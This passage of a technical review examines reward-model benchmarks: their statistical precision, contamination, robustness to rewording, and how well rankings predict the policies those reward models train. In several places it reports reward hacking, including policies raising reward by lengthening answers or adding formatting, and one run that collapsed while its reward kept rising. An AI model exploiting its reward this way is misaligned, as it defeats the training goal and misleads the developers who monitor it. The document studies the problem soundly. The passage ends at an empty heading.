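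Comparing two models requires a margin of error for the difference between their scores. For the gap between first and second place, that margin would be about 3.0 points if the two models had been tested on separate sets of prompts. The actual margin is narrower because they were tested on the same prompts, and a prompt that is hard for one is often hard for the other.

On precise instructions, for example, the leader got 106 of the 160 items right and the second-placed LMUnit got 87, a difference of 11.9 points. If each model had been tested on different prompts, the margin of error on this difference would be 10.6 points. But they shared the same prompts. If the leader alone was right on 29 items and LMUnit alone on 10 (an invented split that matches the actual difference of 19 items), the other 121 items favor neither model, and the margin falls to 7.4 points.

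If the two models' results on each prompt had a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error on the difference between their overall averages would fall from 3.0 to 2.1 points. The first-placed model is therefore probably better than the second on prompts like these, but the evidence is borderline. The evidence that it is better than the fifth-placed model, which it leads by 4.6 points, is much stronger.

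The top model's score also tends to be too high, because a model is more likely to come first when the prompts happen to suit it. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, call this bias the winner's curse. To estimate it, they repeatedly draw a smaller random set of tasks from a benchmark and rank the models again. They measure how far each new winner's score exceeds its score on all the tasks, then scale the average excess to the benchmark's full size.

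On SWE-bench Verified, with 173 models and 500 tasks, this lowered the scores of the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. The method placed 13 models in a top group whose order couldn't be determined from the data. The record score on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of the increases were smaller than the estimated bias.

The same problem should arise on *RewardBench 2*, which ranks more than 100 models on a few hundred prompts per domain, although Xu and colleagues didn't study reward benchmarks. It also affects Malik and colleagues' comparison of base models and training data, which reported the best of several training runs for each combination. Combinations with more runs had more chances of a lucky score.

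These calculations don't account for wrong labels. The leader missed only about eight of the 495 Focus items, so a few mislabeled items could explain a noticeable share of its errors.

### What counts as the right answer elsewhere?

Other reward benchmarks use different evidence to decide which answer is better. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), a work that tests a new kind of reward model on several of them, describes their designs. The main differences are these:

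| Benchmark | What makes an answer right | Format |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | Known results, code tests, deliberate errors in the wrong answer, or a rule about refusing | Nine pairs for each of 1,327 prompts |
| RMB | An LLM judge's preference | Pairs and longer lists |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), preference part | Users' votes on Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots | Pairs |
| PPE, correctness part | Known results and automatic checks | 32 answers to each of 2,555 prompts |
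| JudgeBench | Factual and logical correctness | Pairs |

RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can identify the right answer regardless of style. Each prompt has three versions of the right answer and three of the wrong one, which differ in length and formatting. The reward model compares every right version with every wrong one. The most informative comparison is between a short, plain right answer and a long, well-formatted wrong one.

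*Patterning in Practice* (2026), a study of removing biases from reward models, gives the sizes of RM-Bench's categories. For 529 math and 228 coding prompts, a known result or a test determines which answer is right. For 129 chat prompts, the wrong answer is a GPT-4o answer with factual errors added. Another 284 prompts call for a refusal, and 157 sound alarming but should be answered, such as one about killing an enemy in a video game. A reward model that always favors refusals would therefore lose points.

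The benchmark has nine pairs for each of its 1,327 prompts, or 11,943 comparisons, but these give less precision than 11,943 separate prompts would. A reward model that can't identify the correct answer to a math problem will probably do poorly on all nine pairs. The margin of error therefore depends mainly on the number of prompts, and a calculation that treats every pair as a new item will probably make it too small.

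RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness broadly, but it uses an LLM judge, so a high score partly measures agreement with that judge, including its biases.

The correctness part of PPE avoids this by using answers that a program can check. Its prompts come from well-known tests such as MATH and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Malik and colleagues point out that developers also evaluate their trained policies on these tests, so a reward model that had seen the questions could seem to predict good training results. The preference part uses new prompts from real users, but people disagree about which answer is better, so even an excellent reward model can't agree with every vote.

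In results from Lai and colleagues, the ranking of two Gemini models depends on the source of the right answers. Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.0% on their *RewardBench 2* pairs, slightly above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 90.1%, but on PPE's human votes it scored 62.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69.8%. A model that judges facts and instructions better doesn't necessarily predict what users like better.

Malik and colleagues nevertheless found that the benchmarks largely agreed on 17 of their own reward models. Scores on *RewardBench 2* correlated at 0.96 with those on RM-Bench and at 0.89 with those on PPE's human votes. But three of the 17 models were made deliberately bad by training them on data with the preferences reversed. *RewardBench 2* and RM-Bench ranked all three at the bottom, while the human votes ranked two at the bottom and the third in the middle.

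The correlations fall to about 0.78 for RM-Bench and 0.46 for the human votes when recalculated from the published scores of the other 14. Wang cites an even lower correlation, 0.03, between *RewardBench 2* and the human votes, from the report on Skywork-Reward-V2. Most of the benchmarks can identify a broken reward model, but they differ much more in which of several good ones they rank first.

### When reward models have seen the test

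Some of the top models on the first *RewardBench* had accidentally been trained on its prompts. In a note, *MagPie RewardBench Contamination*, Lambert traced the overlap to Skywork's original set of 80,000 preference pairs. Part of that set came from Magpie, a method that gives a language model an empty conversation and has it write the user's question. Llama 3.1 405B had produced questions almost identical to some in the benchmark, probably because Meta had trained it on some of those questions.

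Lambert's program looked for runs of at least seven words that appeared in both sets. It found 673 matches, including 233 for the 447 math prompts and 297 for the 984 coding prompts. The number of affected prompts may be lower, since the program searched each part of the Skywork data separately and could count a prompt twice. Some matches may also be ordinary phrases rather than copied questions.

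*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that Skywork then removed 4,957 overlapping pairs, about 6% of the data. On *RewardBench 2*, which uses new prompts, Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model scored 75.8% when trained on the original data and 75.3% when trained on the cleaned data. The overlapping pairs therefore made little difference to how well the model judged responses to new prompts.

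Malik and colleagues also found that scores on the old and new benchmarks agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for their own. They suggest that some developers may have tuned their models to the first benchmark. This could happen without copying any of the benchmark's prompts into the training data if a developer tries many training sets and keeps the one that produces the highest-scoring model.

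Contamination distorts a ranking more when it helps only some of the models. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared 47 public language models on original and reworded questions from four general benchmarks. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. When they added models that researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions, one of these fell 17 places on the reworded version of a math benchmark.

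Their public models seem to have had similar exposure to the questions, so their scores rose together. I'm less optimistic about reward models, because only those trained on the Skywork data or its descendants had the advantage Lambert described.

### Rewording that should change nothing

Searching for shared phrases can't detect a rewritten question. Another check is to reword the test in ways that shouldn't affect the answer. For example, a typo in a problem shouldn't make a reward model switch from preferring the correct solution to preferring the wrong one. Malik and colleagues describe reWordBench, which Wu and colleagues released in 2025, as a version of *RewardBench* with small surface changes such as typos and paraphrases, and they cite that work as evidence that reward models are surprisingly brittle.

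A reward model that has never seen the benchmark can still fail this test if it is sensitive to wording. Checking whether one model's score drops far more than those of similar reward models helps distinguish this sensitivity from prior exposure to the benchmark.

Wang did this with five Skywork reward models on JudgeBench. Its 154 knowledge questions end with an instruction to repeat the letter of the chosen option five times, as in "KKKKK." The instruction only makes the answer easier for a program to find. Wang removed it, along with the repeated letters in the answers:

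| Skywork reward model | Original score | After the change | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2, Llama 8B, experimental release | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 |
| V2, Llama 8B | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 |
| V2, Qwen3 8B | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 |
| First version, original data | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 |
| First version, cleaned data | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 |

All five lost at least 4.6 points, so some sensitivity to wording seems normal. The experimental release lost more than twice as much as any other and fell behind the standard Llama version, which it had led by 5.8 points. This is the release that Liu and colleagues trained on additional pairs with the preferences swapped. Those pairs may have included JudgeBench questions or very similar ones.

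Wang treats the result as suggestive rather than conclusive, which is fair because the training data isn't public and the 13.6-point drop is a net loss of 21 questions, compared with seven to nine for the others. The standard Llama version, which leads the *RewardBench 2* table, had the smallest drop of the five.

*RewardBench 2* had an advantage in that first comparison because Ai2 released it only a month before the Skywork-Reward-V2 report. Its prompts and answers have been public since June 2025, so any reward model trained since then could have learned from them. Wang proposes that rankings mark which developers publish their training data, and that at least some benchmarks keep their test items private.

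## Does a higher-ranked reward model train a better model?

Higher-ranked reward models usually give better results in best-of-N sampling, where they pick one of several finished answers. Rankings are much less useful for training. They help rule out reward models too poor to use, but among the decent ones a higher score often doesn't lead to a better policy, and in some experiments it was associated with a worse one.

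### The first tests

The most direct test is to train a policy with each of many reward models and have people compare the results, but this is expensive. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) replaced the people with another reward model. They trained ten reward models from the same Llama model, randomly reversing a different share of the preference labels for each. They then treated each of the ten in turn as the true measure of quality and the other nine as imperfect substitutes.

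For each substitute, they measured how often it agreed with the true reward on answers from the first RewardBench, and how much a policy gained from it. With J for the average true reward of a policy's answers, π_0 for the starting policy, π for the policy optimized with the substitute and π* for the policy optimized with the true reward:

share of possible gain = (J(π) − J(π_0)) / (J(π*) − J(π_0))

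If the starting policy averages 1.0, and training raises it to 3.0 with the true reward and to 2.2 with the substitute, the substitute delivers 60% of the possible gain.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues also scored the most accurate substitute by its rank, giving 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. Under PPO its score averaged 0.52, while a random pick from nine would average 0.31. Choosing by accuracy is therefore better than guessing but often misses the best reward model.

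The relationship is probably weaker for public reward models. These ten differed only in how much random noise their training labels contained, while public models also differ in their systematic biases.

A reward model's accuracy in one subject poorly predicted how much training with it improved performance in that subject. On math prompts, accuracy had a correlation of 0.61 with the gain from best-of-N sampling but only 0.15 with the gain from PPO, possibly because different kinds of prompt influence each other when the same policy trains on them.

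*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark's answers may also be misleading, because during training the reward model scores only the current policy's answers. Wen and colleagues tried testing reward models on answers from the model to be trained, but this didn't consistently help. The correlation rose slightly for PPO, from 0.61 to 0.65, and fell for best-of-N sampling, from 0.75 to 0.64.

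The quality of the test answers mattered more than which model wrote them. The most informative pairs compared a very good answer with a middling one for PPO, and a middling answer with a poor one for best-of-N sampling. This makes sense because PPO moves the policy toward better answers, so the reward model increasingly has to rank good answers against each other. Using more answers per prompt also made the test more predictive, even with the same total amount of labeling.

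In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained policies with different reward models, collected human votes on the results from a large crowdsourcing platform, and checked which of 12 benchmark measures best predicted the votes. This work produced the Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) benchmark.

However, Lai and colleagues note that Frick and colleagues trained their policies with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of preference pairs. In PPO and GRPO, the reward model has to keep scoring new answers as the policy changes. A reward model could do well with DPO and badly with PPO or GRPO.

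### Picking the best of 16 answers

Malik and colleagues tested best-of-N sampling on a much larger scale, using 113 reward models. For each prompt in seven tests, one language model wrote 16 answers, and each reward model picked one to be scored. The tests covered school and competition math (GSM8K and MATH), Python programming (HumanEval+), reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard), trivia (PopQA), instructions with checkable constraints (IFEval) and open-ended chat (AlpacaEval 2).

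Across the 113 reward models, average scores on RewardBench 2 and on these tests had a correlation of 0.87. The Factuality domain was the best single predictor, probably because spotting a false statement helps with most tasks. The Math domain predicted results in mathematics and programming especially well, so a developer who wants to select solutions to math problems can reasonably look at the Math score first.

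Focus and Ties were less predictive, which may only mean that none of the seven tests measures those skills. Results on IFEval and PopQA were harder to predict from any domain and less closely related to results on the other five tests.

Malik and colleagues chose a fairly weak model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, to write the answers. With the stronger models they tried, so many of the 16 answers were correct that the choice of reward model made less difference. A developer who samples from a strong model on easy tasks should therefore expect less benefit from a higher-ranked reward model.

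The correlation also depends on including some very bad reward models. Malik and colleagues published individual best-of-16 results for the 17 reward models they also used for training. Three of these had been trained on reversed preferences. Among the other 14, the correlation with RewardBench 2 is 0.66 when recalculated from the published scores. That is still useful, and much stronger than the relationship they found for training.

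### Training with 17 reward models

Malik and colleagues used PPO to train Tulu 3 8B SFT separately with each of the 17 reward models, on prompts from the Tulu preference data. Ai2 had made this starting model by fine-tuning Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 8B on example answers. It averaged 54.1 on nine tests before PPO, while a version that Ai2 had trained with DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3.

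The table shows eight of the 17 runs. "Llama Instruct" is the version of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta itself trained to follow instructions.

| Reward model built on | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu SFT | Tulu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
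| Tulu SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu SFT | Tulu, reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

Nine of the reward models came from the Tulu family, had Tulu prompts in their training data, and scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on RewardBench 2. The policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, about the same as the DPO version. The best of these policies was trained with the reward model that scored second-lowest of the nine on RewardBench 2.

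The three reward models trained on reversed preferences did score low on RewardBench 2, at 42.0, 21.9 and 6.1, and their policies averaged 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0. A developer could use the benchmark to reject reward models like these, but it didn't help to choose among the nine similar models that scored above about 50.

These results leave out any damage from training too long, because Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from each run, across several settings. Some of the nine reward models might have done worse if the developer had trained for a fixed number of steps.

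### When the reward model comes from another family

The three reward models built on Llama Instruct had the highest RewardBench 2 scores of the 17, but the policies trained with them scored only 54.5 to 56.4. The first and seventh rows of the table give the cleanest comparison, because both reward models were trained on the same preference data for one epoch at the same learning rate. Building the reward model on Llama Instruct instead of Tulu SFT raised its benchmark score by 5.0 points and lowered the trained policy's score by 5.9.

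This is surprising because the two are closely related. Ai2 and Meta both started from the same pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, and only their later training differed. Malik and colleagues used only reward models that share the policy's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), because mixing tokenizers is complicated, so their experiment doesn't show what happens when the reward model and policy are less closely related.

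Prompts also mattered, though less. The two reward models from the right family that were trained only on the Skywork data were used in PPO with Tulu prompts. The policies trained with them scored 57.0 and 58.5, about 2 to 3 points below the plateau.

Together, these five reward models reverse the relationship between the ranking and the results. The correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and the trained policies' scores is +0.72 across all 17 runs, but −0.72 without the three reward models trained on reversed preferences. (Both figures are recalculated from the published scores.) The negative figure comes from the high-scoring outsiders, so it doesn't show that a low score is good. But a developer who downloaded the top scorer of the 17 would have gained 0.4 points from training instead of about 6.

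Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with RM-Bench, PPE and the first RewardBench, so it isn't specific to their own test. The gap also persisted when they reran these reward models with a weaker KL penalty.

They don't establish why the family matters. A reward model's slight bias toward its own base model's answers may push the policy toward answers typical of a different model. But the best-of-16 results complicate this explanation, because the same Llama-based reward models were the best of the 17 at choosing among answers from Tulu SFT, the model that PPO then failed to improve much. These reward models could judge the policy's answers at the start, so the problem probably began as training changed those answers.

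### Copying the recipe

Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy a top reward model's recipe instead of using its checkpoint. A developer would train a new reward model with the top model's preference data and training settings, starting from the policy's own checkpoint or a closely related one. The training data should also include the kinds of prompt that the policy will see during reinforcement learning.

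A developer who likes the reward model in the table's seventh row and follows this advice would get the one in the first row. This copy scores lower on RewardBench 2 than the original but trains a much better policy.

Copying a recipe isn't always possible, though. The 26 million preference pairs used to train Skywork-Reward-V2, the family that leads the published table, aren't public. Training a reward model is also much less convenient than downloading one. But the plateau suggests the recipe doesn't have to be the best available, since even the policy trained with the reward model that scored 49.8 was as good as the DPO version.

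### Success across families

Other teams have trained policies successfully with reward models from a different family. Yin and colleagues used a Llama-based Skywork reward model to train an Alibaba model, and the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 4.3% to 61.2%. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the contrast:

| | Malik and colleagues | Yin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
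| Starting policy | Tulu 3 8B SFT, already fine-tuned | Qwen3-4B-Base, pretrained only |
| Reward model's training data | Up to 350,000 pairs | 26 million pairs |
| KL penalty β | 0.05 | 0 |
| Learning rate | 0.0000003 | 0.000001 |
| Training prompts | Mixed Tulu prompts | Chat prompts, in the run above |

The starting policy is probably the most important difference. Qwen3-4B-Base still had easy gains to make, such as learning when to stop writing. Tulu 3 8B SFT already behaved like an assistant, so further progress depended on finer distinctions. The much larger preference dataset may also have made the Skywork reward model reliable on a wider range of answers.

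A policy trained successfully with a reward model from another model family might have done better with one from its own. Yin and colleagues' comparison of three reward models gives some evidence, because all three learned from the same preference data and one shared the policy's family. The RewardBench 2 scores come from Liu and colleagues, and the last column is the plain average of the policy's nine test results.

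| Reward model | Same family as the policy? | RewardBench 2 | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, built on Llama | No | 74.7 | 55.1 |
| 4B, built on Qwen3 | Yes | 75.5 | 55.9 |
| 8B, built on Llama | No | 84.1 | 56.8 |

The 3B and 4B reward models have similar benchmark scores, and using a reward model from the policy's own family helped at most slightly. The order of the policies matches the ranking, but a reward model's 9.4-point lead on the benchmark became only a 1.7-point lead for the policy it trained. Nearly all of the policy's lead comes from two of the nine tests, AlpacaEval 2 and a set of science questions, and each reward model trained only one policy. The ranking may have predicted a real but small difference.

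Findings about prompts are more consistent. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), Wang, Lee and colleagues at Nvidia report that prompts unfamiliar to the reward model often made training unstable or caused it to collapse. They therefore took their training prompts from the reward model's preference data. They also left out mathematics because it had lowered a policy's score on the AIME 2025 competition by 2%.

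With these precautions, a reward model built on Alibaba's older Qwen2.5 models worked well on a policy built on Qwen3, and the policy's Arena-Hard score rose from 70.0 to 91.0. It therefore seems sensible to match the prompts whenever possible. Matching the family is a reasonable precaution, but the evidence that it is necessary comes mainly from one starting policy.

### Do larger reward models train better policies?

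Wang and colleagues also compared reward models of different sizes. They trained four from the Qwen2.5 series on 82,000 preference pairs and used each to train a 7B reasoning model. Their scores on the first RewardBench rose steadily with size:

| Size of reward model | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| 7B | 92.0 |
| 14B | 93.2 |
| 32B | 93.6 |
| 72B | 95.2 |

The policy trained with the largest reward model scored highest on Arena-Hard, after a statistical adjustment for length and formatting. Its accuracy on AIME 2025 was also about 3% higher than that of the policy trained with the smallest. On programming tests, the choice of reward model changed the result by less than 1%.

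With the 7B reward model, the policy raised its reward by writing longer answers. Its Arena-Hard score was much higher without the adjustment for style than with it, so a good part of its apparent progress came from length and formatting. Answer length stayed much more stable with the 72B reward model. Wang and colleagues had also noticed that smaller reward models' scores depended more on an answer's style than on its overall quality.

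The 3.2-point gap between the smallest and largest reward models means the largest made about 40% fewer errors on the benchmark. But the score doesn't show which errors remain. One reward model might be wrong about a few obscure facts, and another might slightly overrate every long answer. The second would be far more harmful in training, because a policy can make any answer longer.

Training with the smallest reward model also required more adjustments. In the basic setup, performance peaked after 350 steps and then collapsed. Two changes extended training to 950 steps. One averaged the training loss within each answer before averaging across answers, which discouraged growth in length. The other squeezed the rewards into a range from −1 to 1, which limited the effect of extreme scores.

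These changes raised the Arena-Hard score from 46.6 to 50.8, but the style-adjusted score rose only from 43.1 to 45.8. With the 72B reward model, results were as good or slightly better without the changes.

Wang and colleagues conclude that a reward model with a low RewardBench score usually trains a poor policy, but the one with the highest score doesn't always train the best. In their size comparison, the top-ranked reward model did train the best policy, but its ranking may not be the reason, since greater size improved both the benchmark score and the resistance to tricks of style.

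Yin and colleagues got good results with small reward models trained on 26 million pairs. A small reward model trained on only 82,000 pairs may be easier to exploit.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Lai and colleagues found two generative reward models that scored almost the same on three benchmarks but had opposite effects in training. They were Qwen3-14B, a general model from Alibaba, and RRM-32B, a larger model trained specifically to judge answers. HelpSteer3 is a dataset of people's preferences with written comments, and the RewardBench 2 scores are for the easier version, which uses pairs of answers.

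| Benchmark | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1 | 74.7 |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9 | 88.5 |
| PPE, human votes | 65.2 | 65.1 |

Lai and colleagues used each reward model to train Qwen3-8B with PPO under identical settings. The reward model compared every answer with one that another language model had written in advance. The policy received a reward of +1 if its answer won and −1 if it lost or was much too long.

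The policy's average score on eight tests of mathematics, science, programming and general requests rose from 53.9 to 59.1 with Qwen3-14B as the judge, but collapsed with RRM-32B. The reward rose steadily in both runs, so a developer watching only the reward would not have noticed the collapse.

To explain the difference, Lai and colleagues read the reasons the reward models wrote before their verdicts. In one example, a user says a presentation went terribly. The better answer comforts the user and offers practical advice in a bulleted list, while the other is clinical and tells the user to practice more. A reward model picks the better answer, but the reason it writes is that bullet points are easier to scan.

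They call this spurious correctness, which means picking the right answer for a wrong reason. The rate is the share of correct verdicts that have this fault:

spurious correctness = correct verdicts with a wrong reason / all correct verdicts

On RewardBench 2, the rate was 20.1% for Qwen3-14B and 36.7% for RRM-32B. On the other two benchmarks, the rates were 40.0% and 36.9% for Qwen3-14B, and 59.0% and 62.4% for RRM-32B.

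A reward model that favors good formatting can do well on a benchmark if good answers there also tend to be well formatted. Training breaks this correlation, because a policy rewarded for bullet points can add them to a cold answer as easily as to a kind one. Eventually the reward model is comparing answers that are neatly formatted but have no other merit.

### How reliable are the judgements about reasons?

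A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, decided which reasons were wrong. For RewardBench 2, it saw which answer was correct, wrote a reference explanation, and compared each reward model's explanation with that reference. It had instructions to reject explanations that were vague or missed the main point, so some explanations marked "spurious" may have been incomplete rather than wrong.

There may also be several good reasons to prefer an answer, especially when the preference is a human vote with no explanation. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate on RewardBench 2, at 1.7%, which is unsurprising because it wrote the reference explanations and graded the results.

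Lai and colleagues checked 53 of its decisions against human annotators and found close agreement, with an F1 score of 0.90. All 53 came from HelpSteer3, where the reference explanations drew on human comments. The check therefore provides little evidence about the other two benchmarks, where Gemini had only the correct label to work from. A reward model's written reason also may not be what produced its verdict.

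Lai and colleagues also combined accuracy and reasons into a single measure, which they call the fidelity score:

fidelity score = accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness)

For RewardBench 2, this gives 87.9 × 0.799 = 70.2 for Qwen3-14B and 88.5 × 0.633 = 56.0 for RRM-32B. Across the trained policies, the fidelity score on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.92 with the policy's average result, compared with 0.38 for ordinary accuracy.

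Much of that difference depends on the collapsed run. Among the other six policies, which have published averages, the correlation is 0.81 for the fidelity score and 0.66 for accuracy. On HelpSteer3, the correlations are 0.90 and 0.81. The fidelity score still looks better, but six policies are too few to show how much better.

The remaining six reward models were Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, each in an untrained version and two trained ones. Lai and colleagues trained one version of each model by rewarding every correct verdict. They trained the other with their R-Align method, which rewards a correct verdict only if another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, also approves the reason given for it.

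| Judge | Training | Accuracy, RewardBench 2 | Spurious correctness | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 82.7 | 24.6% | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Verdicts only | 89.2 | 25.9% | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Verdicts and reasons | 89.8 | 21.7% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 87.9 | 20.1% | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdicts only | 88.1 | 29.0% | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdicts and reasons | 92.0 | 14.6% | 61.7 |

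Training the 8B judge on verdicts alone raised its accuracy by 6.5 points but slightly lowered the policy's average score. Training on reasons as well gave the best policy at both sizes. These comparisons are better evidence than the correlations because each starts from the same model and uses the same training data.

However, the quality of a judge's reasons doesn't explain every result. Training the 14B judge on verdicts alone raised its rate of spurious correctness from 20.1% to 29.0%, but a policy trained with it still did slightly better than one trained with the untrained judge. For both judges, the method that checked reasons also produced the highest accuracy on RewardBench 2, so part of its advantage could come from better verdicts.

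## Why can an accurate reward model be a poor training signal?

Ranking accuracy depends only on the order of a reward model's scores, but training uses the scores themselves. Accuracy is also measured on answers collected in advance, which the policy may never write, and it counts every ranking error equally.

### How small gaps slow training

Suppose a policy can give three answers to a prompt, each with probability 1/3, and their true values are 1, 0.5 and 0. Reward model A scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, so it ranks every pair correctly. Reward model B scores them 1.0, 0 and 0.2, so it reverses the last two and ranks two of the three pairs correctly.

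In this simplified policy, each answer has an adjustable number called a logit, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. (A real language model has logits for tokens instead of whole answers.) Policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO and GRPO, adjust a policy in the direction that raises its average reward fastest. Here, one step is

change in logit = learning rate × probability of the answer × (its score − the average score)

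The difference in brackets is the answer's advantage. With a learning rate of 0.1, the two reward models give these changes:

| True value | A's score | Change in logit | B's score | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.51 | +0.0003 | 1.0 | +0.020 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | −0.013 |
| 0 | 0.49 | −0.0003 | 0.2 | −0.007 |

The policy's average true value rises from 0.5 to 0.5001 with A and to 0.5045 with B, so the less accurate reward model produces about 40 times the gain. B ranks two answers in the wrong order, but this does little harm because both score below B's average of 0.4, so both become less likely.

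A is better for best-of-N sampling because it always picks the best answer in the sample, however small the gap, while B picks the worst answer over the middling one whenever the best is missing. This may help explain why rankings predict best-of-N results better than training results.

### Reward variance

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues measure the gaps with reward variance. For one prompt, this is

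reward variance = average of (score − average score)² over the answers the policy writes

It is about 0.00007 for A and 0.187 for B. Unlike ranking accuracy, it depends on the policy as well as the reward model.

Low variance makes the gradient small because, in the step formula, an answer's effect on the policy depends on its probability multiplied by its advantage, which is its score minus the average. When the variance is low, likely answers score close to the average and answers with unusual scores are rare, so this product is small for every answer.

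Razin and colleagues prove that when the variance is low, the gradient doesn't grow quickly after the first few steps either, so training stays slow. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3, so cutting the variance to a thousandth raises this minimum time tenfold. The result holds for both the reward model's score and true quality. It is only a lower bound, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast progress.

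They prove two more results for simplified policies like the one above. First, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be fast if it scores one good answer far above everything else. Second, the best reward model depends on the policy. Suppose one reward model gives high scores only to plain condolence notes and another only to condolence poems, and both kinds of note are equally good. A policy that almost never writes poems learns very little from the second reward model, because the scores it gets are nearly constant.

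Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as a stand-in for true quality, and a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters as the policy. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores into a narrower range without changing their order. They put all the scores on a common scale before measuring the variance.

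| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts with the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Three quarters | 0.616 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| Half | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| A quarter | 0.438 | 61.6 | 75.4 |
| None | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

After one pass through the training prompts, reward variance correlated with the gain in true quality at 0.83. Accuracy correlated negatively with the gain, at −0.28 when measured on the policy's answers and −0.51 when measured on UltraFeedback. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94. A trained reward model could even work better than ArmoRM in the first couple of passes, but not in longer runs.

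These correlations come from only six reward models, and the accuracy correlations are negative partly because they include the squeezed model, which was built to have very little variance. Among the five trained models, variance and accuracy on the policy's answers rise together, so either could explain which policy improved more. The evidence that variance matters on its own therefore comes largely from the squeezed model. The table gives stronger evidence against relying on accuracy measured on other models' answers. Of the five trained models, the one with the highest accuracy on UltraFeedback had the lowest accuracy on the policy's own answers.

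Razin and colleagues also trained several Pythia and Llama policies with four public reward models, whose scores on the first RewardBench ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The best reward model depended on the policy. The lowest-ranked model, RM-Gemma-2B, gave rewards with the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but true quality did not rise as much because the model was too inaccurate.

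Small gaps between reward scores could also explain why the Llama-based reward models in Malik and colleagues' experiment were good at picking answers but trained poor policies. Checking this would require measuring how much their scores vary across answers from the policy being trained.

### What GRPO's division changes

Razin and colleagues ran their main experiments with RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other answers in the group from each answer's reward. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that, apart from a constant factor, this is equivalent to GRPO without the division by the group's standard deviation.

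The division removes the difference in scale between A and B. For a group that contains each of the three answers once, GRPO turns A's scores into +1.22, 0 and −1.22, and B's into +1.39, −0.93 and −0.46. With the same learning rate as before, the true value rises by 0.014 with A and 0.010 with B. A, the accurate reward model, now produces about a third more improvement than B, whereas before it produced a fortieth as much.

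However, this assumes that A's tiny gaps reflect quality. Suppose that irrelevant details of wording shift every score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05. B's scores still mostly reflect quality, but about 97% of the variance in A's scores is noise, and A scores the best answer above the worst only 61% of the time. These random differences would cause tiny updates without the division, but GRPO enlarges them until they move the policy as much as a clear difference in quality would.

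*RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for multi-step tasks, derives a lower bound on the squared error of GRPO's update. For a given amount of noise, the bound is inversely proportional to the reward variance. The bound falls when the policy writes more answers to each prompt. Multiplying a reward model's scores by a constant doesn't help, because it also scales the noise.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) shows the effect in experiments that trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on open-ended requests, with an ordinary reward model scoring its answers. Leaving out the division raised the model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 48.7% to 52.6%. Its creative writing score on a newer version of Arena-Hard rose from 61.1 to 68.1, though the margins of error for those two scores overlap slightly. In mathematics, where every reward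 was exactly zero or one, the division made little difference.

Rewards based on votes can cause a more extreme version of the problem. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trained language models to recommend items, rewarding them by how many people had named each item. If only one item in a group of recommendations had been named, and by only one person out of 40, it could earn the same advantage as a unanimous choice. One run with this reward diverged after about 850 steps, but that is a worst case, since another run with a different model and a control on length trained normally.

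### Errors that help

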